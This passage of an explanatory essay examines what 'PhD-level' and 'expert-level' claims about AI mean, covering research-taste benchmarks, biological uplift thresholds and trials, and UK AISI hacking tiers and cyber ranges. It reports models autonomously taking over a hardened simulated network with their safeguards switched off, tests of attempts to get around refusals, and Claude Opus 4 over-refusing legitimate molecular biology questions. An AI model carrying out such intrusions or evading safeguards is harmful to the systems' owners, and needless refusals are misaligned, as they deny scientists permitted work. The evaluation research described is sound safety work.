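The harder problem is that each GPQA question has a known answer that fits in one line, and the experts who checked it had to agree on that answer. Researchers spend most of their time on questions that nobody can answer yet, often ones where specialists disagree. There were good reasons to leave such questions out of GPQA, but without them the test covers a PhD student's knowledge more than their ability to do research.

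Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, has the same limit. Its makers warned that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own (quoted in University of Sydney, 2026).

Andrew Bean, whose team reviewed 445 benchmarks, warned about the same inference in medicine. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a high score on medical exam questions, which people might wrongly take to show "doctor-level expertise". In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues compare such claims to the message in LinkedIn's puzzle games that a player is smarter than 95% of CEOs. The player may really have finished a sudoku faster than 95% of the CEOs who tried it, but that is a poor way to find out who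 is smarter.

Bean and his co-authors' first recommendation is to define what a test is supposed to measure. About half of the papers they reviewed had not clearly done this. Altman had not defined "PhD-level" either. A few weeks after GPT-5 launched, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow tried to define it in *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He proposed the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. He did not think knowing facts was enough, because anyone can look them up.

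Many PhD programs test this with an oral exam, in which the student answers questions about a list of papers. Fortnow gave GPT-5 a version of this exam using two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One showed that the algorithm was optimal and the other that it was not, so a student would have to explain how both could be right. Fortnow found the answers a little too technical, but thought GPT-5 would probably have passed.

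A reader replied that oral exams work well for people because people can't remember a lot of material without understanding it. As with the bar exam, a good answer is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model.

Another reader thought GPT-5 was as insightful as any good PhD student in a half-hour conversation, but could not keep working on one problem for months. Fortnow also treated original research as a higher standard. As of September 2025, he had not gotten any language model to make real progress on an open question, and had seen few examples of anyone else doing so. He thought GPT-5 might have PhD-level expertise but could not replace the students who do the research.

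That month, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense (Tangermann, *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*). He accepted that the models had "some capabilities that are PhD level", but said they could still make simple mistakes in high-school mathematics and even in counting. He also said they could not notice a pattern in one subject and apply it to another, as great scientists do.

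The two complaints imply very different standards. Practically everyone with a PhD in physics can count, but most are not great scientists, and many have never carried an important idea from one field to another. A model that can't do that could still be as good as an ordinary PhD holder. Hassabis had a commercial reason to criticize OpenAI's claim, and Tangermann points out that Google's own models had similar problems, but the complaint about counting does not depend on who made it. People who hire a physicist don't check her addition, and the term "PhD-level" encouraged people to treat GPT-5 the same way.

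### Proofs that no PhD requires

AI met Fortnow's higher standard about a year after he set it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

In December Anthropic published a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem. Spinning a globe leaves the points on its axis in place, so the axis is a smaller space that the rotation maps into itself. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space with infinitely many dimensions, also maps some smaller space into itself. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no smaller space into itself except the trivial one that contains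 only zero.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, came between the two. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September, OpenAI had also published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers alongside GPT-6 Astra.

A PhD thesis in mathematics has to contain something new, but it can be modest. One of Fortnow's readers would have called a model PhD-level if it could extend the theorem in an existing paper to another case when told to, and ask sensible questions along the way. No department expects a student to settle a problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades. Nearly all of those specialists had PhDs, so "PhD-level" greatly understates what these models can do with a well-known open problem.

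These successes didn't require all of a researcher's skills. Other people had already found the problems, stated them precisely and shown that they mattered. A correct proof is also easy to recognize, at least when a computer can check it. But a PhD student has to learn to judge whether an idea is worth a year's work before anyone knows how it will turn out.

### Choosing between research proposals

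Researchers call this kind of judgment research taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested it in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They started with 45 research questions, such as why defenses against malicious instructions work in tests and then fail in use. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three research proposals for each question. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

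At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher had the same preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues found many reasons for this in the transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 23% the researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work. Discussion raised agreement to 68% for judgments that a researcher was strongly confident about.

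To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice in 77% of these pairs, and a model that guessed would agree in 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed in 60%, the best result of any model. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models at the time, did about as well as guessing.

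Fable 5 got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, while random guessing would average 46. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance, or not far behind the researchers. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models scored at or below chance, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's preferred setup.

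For many pairs, Baig and colleagues calculated the human score by combining scores from different people, because no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where they could compare one researcher directly with another, the two agreed 83% of the time. All these figures apply only to pairs that seemed clear-cut to at least one researcher. On ordinary pairs, experts disagree so often that it is hard to say what "expert-level" judgment would be.

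Some of the models' errors may have little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same setup, it got only about four of the other 18 right, compared with the nine expected from guessing. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Firestone's distinction applies here too, because a habit of sticking closely to the question can hide whatever judgment a model has.

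A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote relatively little before answering and could not search the web. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting, but it did not reliably help the other models.

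The most serious objection is that the test rewards agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points every time it disagreed with them.

### Judgment when results come back quickly

Models do much better when an experiment can show who was right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and people eight AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The test-taker described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported the result, so the test-taker's programming skill made no difference. The test-taker then decided what to try next, until the experiments had used 40 hours of processor time or five days had passed.

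A model's compute multiplier is the computing time a person needs to reach a result divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same result. If the person needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Twenty-four experts took part in the study, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt at each problem became the human baseline.

Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Because there were only eight problems, the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, but even 1.15 would make it slightly faster than the experts. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have improved much more slowly.

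These results are compatible with the ones from TASTE. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, clear feedback, so a model could try an idea, see that it failed and try another the same day. The proposals in TASTE were for projects meant to last about four months, and the models had to judge them without seeing any results, much as a supervisor does when deciding which project to give a new student.

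A third test, *IdeaTaste* (2026), compares models' ideas with papers that scientists later published, and counts an AI proposal as a match if it resembles one of them. An unmatched proposal could still be a good idea that nobody pursued, but experts who did not know who had written what judged these proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that also had no match. The human papers had an advantage because scientists usually publish ideas that have already worked. Still, the result makes it less likely that models do badly on these tests only because their preferences differ from people's.

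The people in TASTE had six months to four years of research experience, about as much as a PhD student, so they are a suitable group for judging the label. The models agreed with the group's clearest preferences less often than its own members did. On this evidence, "PhD-level" overstates how well models choose between safety projects, though it is far too low a description of their proofs.

### A rough guide to specific tasks

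Defenders of the phrase can say that it was only ever a rough guide. Murati limited her forecast to specific tasks, and OpenAI limited its claim about o1 to some of the problems a PhD holder should be able to solve. Hassabis accepts this limited use too. The comparison was also informative in 2024, when people who had given up on chatbots for chemistry had good reason to try them again. The chemist Andrew White said then that chatbots had hardly improved at supporting scientific work since GPT-4, and that the o1 series had changed this.

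The defense is weaker for GPT-5, because Altman named no tasks and promised an expert in "any area". He did say at the briefing that GPT-5 *felt* like an expert. That is a fair way to describe a conversation, and Fortnow's reader had the same impression after half an hour. But people also use these models for work that takes much longer than a conversation, and they can't tell from an impression which parts of that work to check.

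Once a developer names the tasks, the degree is most useful for defining a comparison group. A reader who sees "It got 95% of these science questions right, and people with PhDs got 70%" learns what was tested and how hard it is for specialists. "PhD-level" leaves out both and also suggests that the model has the other skills people gain while earning the degree.

By late 2026, "PhD-level" could mislead even someone who took it as a rough guide. A mathematician told that a model was PhD-level might give it routine steps in a proof but not think to try it on the famous problem she had given up on. The head of a safety team might let the same model choose which projects to fund, expecting it to choose about as well as a junior colleague. On pairs like those in TASTE, the best model in August would have disagreed with the experts' choice 40% of the time, compared with 23% for another researcher.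 Calling the model "beyond PhD-level" would help the mathematician, but it would make the head of the safety team trust the model even more.

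## Novice and expert tiers in biological risk thresholds

AI developers also use "novice" and "expert" when they assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Here the words mostly describe the person getting help, not the model. Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They define the biological thresholds largely by uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. A model's answers would give no uplift to a virologist who already knew them, even if they helped a chemistry student a great deal.

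### Why it matters who gets the help

Far more people have some scientific training than know how to work with dangerous viruses. If a model gave novices an expert's ability, many more people could carry out an attack, and a few of them might want to. Experts are few and already have much of the necessary skill. Helping them, or a team working for a government, would add few possible attackers but could let them make something worse than any existing weapon.

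A simple formula separates the two dangers:

Expected deaths = N × s × d

N is the number of people or teams who try, s is the chance that each succeeds, and d is the number of deaths a successful attack causes. All the figures below are invented.

| Attackers | N | s | d | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without the model | 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Novices with the model | 100 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
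| Expert teams without the model | 2 | 5% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expert teams with the model | 2 | 5% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

AI assistance increases the danger from novices because more of them succeed, and the danger from expert teams because a successful attack does much more harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly associates its lower biological threshold with more frequent attacks using known threats, and its higher one with a new threat that "could cause millions of deaths".

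In practice, nobody knows these numbers. Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. A company can describe the person a model might help much more easily than it can estimate how many people would die.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July 2026. The safeguards in the table include security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who steals them can remove the model's other protections.

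| Threshold | Person or team | Help described | Safeguard triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Protections against misuse before release, and stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Developing "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completing the whole process "without human intervention" | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
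| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, constant testing and stronger security |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | A substitute for "scarce human expertise" | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |
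| Google, tracked level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift creating a material risk of "significant but not severe harm" | Safeguards, and a review of the remaining risk before release |
| Google, critical level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Uplift causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same, plus a written safety case and security against insiders and well-resourced criminals |

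In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework in September, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking (OpenAI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*).

The companies do not all define a novice the same way. OpenAI describes one as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. Google refers to an attacker's resources, not training, so its definition could cover a skilled virologist with little money. An experiment on undergraduates is therefore more relevant to OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds than to Google's.

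OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a model that helps an expert, whereas Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes one that replaces an expert. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists if it didn't have the model. Anthropic's threshold therefore places new PhD holders among the people who need an expert's help.

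The newer thresholds rely more on outcomes. Anthropic names its two thresholds after the type of weapon, non-novel or novel. It revised the novel-weapon threshold in May 2026 to ["better track the threat model of concern"](Anthropic).

Google's two levels cover the same actors and differ only in the scale of the harm. One of the two conditions for OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't refer to a person, because a model that can run the whole process itself would be equally dangerous whether a novice or an expert used it.

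Uplift also depends on the starting point. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed starting point prevents small gains from adding up unnoticed. If each of five successive models made a novice 30% more likely to succeed than the one before, none would look much more dangerous than the last, but the fifth would make success 3.7 times as likely as it was at the start.

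### Scoring like a virologist

"Expert-level" can mean that a model answers questions as well as an expert, or that it lets a novice do what an expert can do. The first is much easier to test. The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 and run by SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks before their release. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out openly hazardous material. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The question writers chose knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web.

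The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts experts' accuracy at 21.1% on the questions without pictures. That is low, but random guessing would score lower still. SecureBio's question-and-answer tests require either a free answer or the selection of every correct option, and someone choosing at random among five options would find the right combination about once in 32 tries.

Models score much higher. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test, above every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore every expert. The next model, from June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

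The comparison with experts is rough because they usually answered only some of the questions. On another SecureBio test, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, one expert beat GPT-5.5 but had answered just two questions. The virology result is more reliable because GPT-5.5 outscored all the experts.

GPT-5.5 also got nearly half of the virology questions wrong. An expert might notice a bad answer, but a novice probably wouldn't. So the label "better than every expert" is weak evidence of how far a novice could get by following the model's advice.

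A model that withholds detail can also help experts more than novices. SecureBio's staff found that GPT-5.5 often discussed dangerous topics in general terms but withheld practical instructions. They thought this would limit its value to novices, but that the general discussion might still help experienced scientists choose a research direction. They also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual refusals and found that it gave experts meaningful uplift, although its judgment was limited enough that people still had to guide it.

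### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models make novices more capable. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, about half from biological subjects. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

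The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

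People with models did slightly better on other measures. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked progress through 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

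Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be, because they added the analysis after low completion rates had made their planned comparisons uninformative.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, an increase that would matter for assessing weapons risk. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out an effect of that size.

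No experts attempted the tasks, so the trial has no expert baseline. But 73 of the 77 novices with access to models failed to finish the core tasks, and it's hard to believe that trained virologists would have done so badly. The mid-2025 models did not turn the novices into experts in eight weeks.

### Larger gains at a computer

Novices gained far more from models on computer-based tasks than on laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without access to models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of this range is just above 2.62, the high end of Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task. The two studies measured different things,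 but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

One reason for the gap is that a person at a computer can often submit the model's answer unchanged. The models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so some participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, somebody has to do the work by hand and notice when it is going wrong. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone use equipment teaches things that a written explanation leaves out.

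Help with planning alone could still matter. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of making a sound plan and, with such a plan, a 5% chance of carrying it out. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, the chance of completing the project rises from 1% to 4%, even though the novice is no better at carrying out the plan. But the participants in the laboratory had to make their own plans, so a fourfold gain should have shown up in their results. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and participants who used them chose the right materials about as often as those who didn't.

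Novices may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded a picture, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. Using the models more might not have helped, since the heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In Bean and colleagues' study, members of the public had similar trouble when they asked models for medical advice.

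Newer models might do better in the laboratory. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the trial, and current models make fewer mistakes and can carry out more of a task themselves. Nobody can estimate the size of any improvement from test scores, though, because the trial began with models that developers had already found to be strong on biology tests. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the greatest harm the most capable models could do.

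### Acting on test scores before anyone proves uplift

In 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code, as High in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice enough to meet that threshold. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had done so. A low score on a suitable test can help rule out a danger, even though a high score does not establish one.

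The main argument for this approach is that waiting could lead to serious harm. A company can loosen a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't undo an attack or recall stolen weights. Good trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5 two months later. A similar trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from such a low completion rate.

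The laboratory results suggest that test scores exaggerate how much models help novices, which is a reason not to base thresholds on them. The virology test also can't show which models are more dangerous once they all outscore every expert. If a company set its threshold at expert performance on that test, every new leading model would trigger the same safeguards, whether or not it helped novices more than the last one.

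Safeguards also hinder legitimate scientists. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on a SecureBio test covering molecular biology methods that any laboratory in the field needs. Refusals on that scale could slow work on vaccines and treatments. If an equally capable model without safeguards is freely available, restricting one company's model may do little to stop an attacker. Google's framework allows the company to take this into account.

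More precise filters can interfere less with scientists' work. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of harmless biology requests but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. When a filter interferes so little with legitimate use, a high score on a capability test is reason enough to add one. It is a much weaker reason to halt development, which OpenAI's framework requires at the Critical threshold, because answering questions about known problems is very different from helping to create a new threat.

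ChatGPT agent was rated High for biology because OpenAI could not rule out that it would make novices capable of building a weapon. The rating did not mean that anyone had observed this. Hong and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on how much uplift counts as meaningful, so even a much larger trial might not settle what rating a model should get. Some people would consider a 1.4-fold gain far too much when a single success could kill thousands, though the same gain would be modest in a study of homework help.

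## Apprentice, practitioner and expert tiers in tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, also uses "expert", but to describe tasks. It sorts its hacking tests into four tiers (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert) by how skilled a person would have to be to do them. A model that completes an expert-level task has therefore done one thing that usually takes an expert, but it may not be able to do the rest of an expert's job.

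### How a task gets its tier

Most of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the test-taker must break into a prepared computer system and find a hidden piece of text. In a joint report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain how UK AISI rated 47 of them. Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed its level, and an in-house security researcher then adjusted the levels for consistency. The reviewers also knew how human competitors had done on 15 tasks from a public competition, but they relied on their own judgment for the other 32.

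The scale ran from 0, for no skills, to 6, for a well-resourced nation state. No task in that test went above 4, the expert level. Reviewers rated each task separately in up to nine areas, such as finding weaknesses or working with networks, so one task could be apprentice-level in one area and non-expert in another. The report warns that there is "no guarantee" that the tasks resemble the real work of people at each level.

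It describes an apprentice as having one to three years of professional experience and a practitioner as having three to ten. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, instead describes apprentice-level tasks as needing less than one year of experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, returns to one to three years. These numbers are less precise than they look, because they describe the reviewers' idea of an apprentice rather than actual apprentices who took the test.

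AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AISI uses these times to calculate time horizons, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. The times don't show how much experience a task requires, since an expert might need only an hour for something an apprentice could not do in a month.

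### Success rates by tier

In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best ones averaged 50%, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. The joint report gave o1 a score of 46% on apprentice tasks in December 2024, but comparing that with the 50% understates the following year's progress. O1 got credit for a task if any one of ten attempts worked, while the 50% is an average success rate.

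Progress then sped up sharply. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. The other success rates in the table are approximate, because gentic.news read them off a chart. The task counts come from the 70-task set AISI used in July.

| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks | Mythos Preview's success rate | Token limit per attempt |
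|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 | about 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 | about 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 | about 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 | 73% | 50 million |

There are only eight expert tasks, so one that the model always solves or always fails moves the score by 12.5 percentage points. Mythos Preview seems to have done better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice ones, but it could use twenty times as many tokens on the practitioner tasks, so this doesn't prove that they are easier. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that several rival models did about as well as Mythos Preview on apprentice tasks.

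### Did models clear the tiers in the human order?

Models have broadly progressed through the tiers in order. They became fairly good at the lowest tier first, then at apprentice tasks, and completed no expert tasks until April 2025. However, AISI does not appear to have published how often a model solved an expert task while failing an apprentice one.

Going by the averages, if one of Mythos Preview's apprentice attempts and one of its expert attempts were picked at random, the model would have failed the apprentice task and solved the expert one roughly 11% of the time (0.15 × 0.73). The reverse would happen roughly 23% of the time. The smaller token limit on apprentice tasks probably explains some of the 11%. Still, a manager would be surprised if an employee with ten years' experience failed apprentice work so often.

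An older test gives better evidence about individual tasks. US AISI and UK AISI list o1's results on 40 public challenges, along with the time the first human team took to solve each one, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. o1 solved all twelve challenges that took people less than 29 minutes, six of the twelve in between, and none of the sixteen that took more than 75 minutes. If each challenge o1 solved is paired with each one it failed, the solved challenge had taken people less time in 95% of the pairs.

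That is a strong match with the human order, partly because the times vary enormously. The exceptions are in the middle of the range. No model solved one cryptography challenge that took the first team 29 minutes, but in all ten attempts o1 solved another that had taken 42 minutes. The human times are also a noisy measure of difficulty, because the clock started with the competition and a team may have left an easy challenge until later.

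AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests one reason for the match. The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens a model needs, even in the successful attempt that uses the fewest. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts models off on the longest tasks first, which may partly explain why their scores follow the human order of difficulty. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more.

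By May 2026 the order of difficulty was less clear. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt. In April, with the same limit, it had failed about 15% of its attempts at apprentice tasks. The May results may come from a newer version of the model, so the comparison isn't exact. But AISI says that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, while easily completing others that people find hard.

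Progress from one model to the next is uneven too. Across AISI's tests of hacking and other skills, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. A person who goes from practitioner to expert may get rusty at a few things, but is unlikely to get worse at a tenth of her old tasks.

### From single tasks to whole networks

A real attack on a company involves many steps, and tests of single skills can't show whether a model can complete a whole attack. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model must plan and carry out every step. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

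Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial equipment, in three of ten. The first version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems, so its failure there was no evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial ones.

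Both ranges were easy targets in some ways, because nobody was defending them and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its protections are stronger, and the designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never took control of them.

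GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that made the task easier:

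- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, as AISI had intended them to.

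The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organizations now depend on cloud services. It had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in real networks. Some of these differences work against the attacker, since old systems and careless users often make a break-in easier.

Tests of single skills showed much less of the gap between the July model and its successors. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of individual network-attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra on 100%. Small differences like this add up over a long task. A model that succeeded at each step of a 32-step attack 94% of the time, with no second chances, would complete the attack only 14% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real models can retry.

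### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's biological thresholds refer to novices and experts, but its thresholds for hacking don't mention a human tier. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of weaknesses that matter in practice.

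A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. GPT-6 Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out Critical.

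Both thresholds describe outcomes, so they don't require a definition of "expert", but people can still disagree about what counts as "hardened" or "novel". A model could also complete every expert-level task in AISI's set without meeting the Critical threshold, if those tasks involved no hardened targets.

AISI's result on Zero Energy is evidence for a Critical rating, mainly under the second condition. The network was hardened, and the models received an objective but no instructions for reaching it. According to Zorz, the models did their own security research and developed new techniques. AISI had seen nothing like this in its earlier ranges.

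The fit isn't perfect. The objective was specific and technical (administrative control of certain systems), whereas a real attacker might ask for something much vaguer, such as stealing a company's research. Because of the configuration error, the result also doesn't show how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. A test on one simulated network can't show that a model would find flaws in "many" real critical systems, as the first condition requires.

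The largest untested question is whether the models could avoid detection by people looking for them. A security team that notices an intruder after two hours might stop an attack that needs fifteen hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only 52% of Irregular's evasion challenges, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular judged that attackers could use GPT-6 Astra to do meaningful harm to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

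AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A person might spot a dead end sooner than the model, or supply a stolen password. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that an attacker would face in the public versions. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

### Cost and number of copies

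GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

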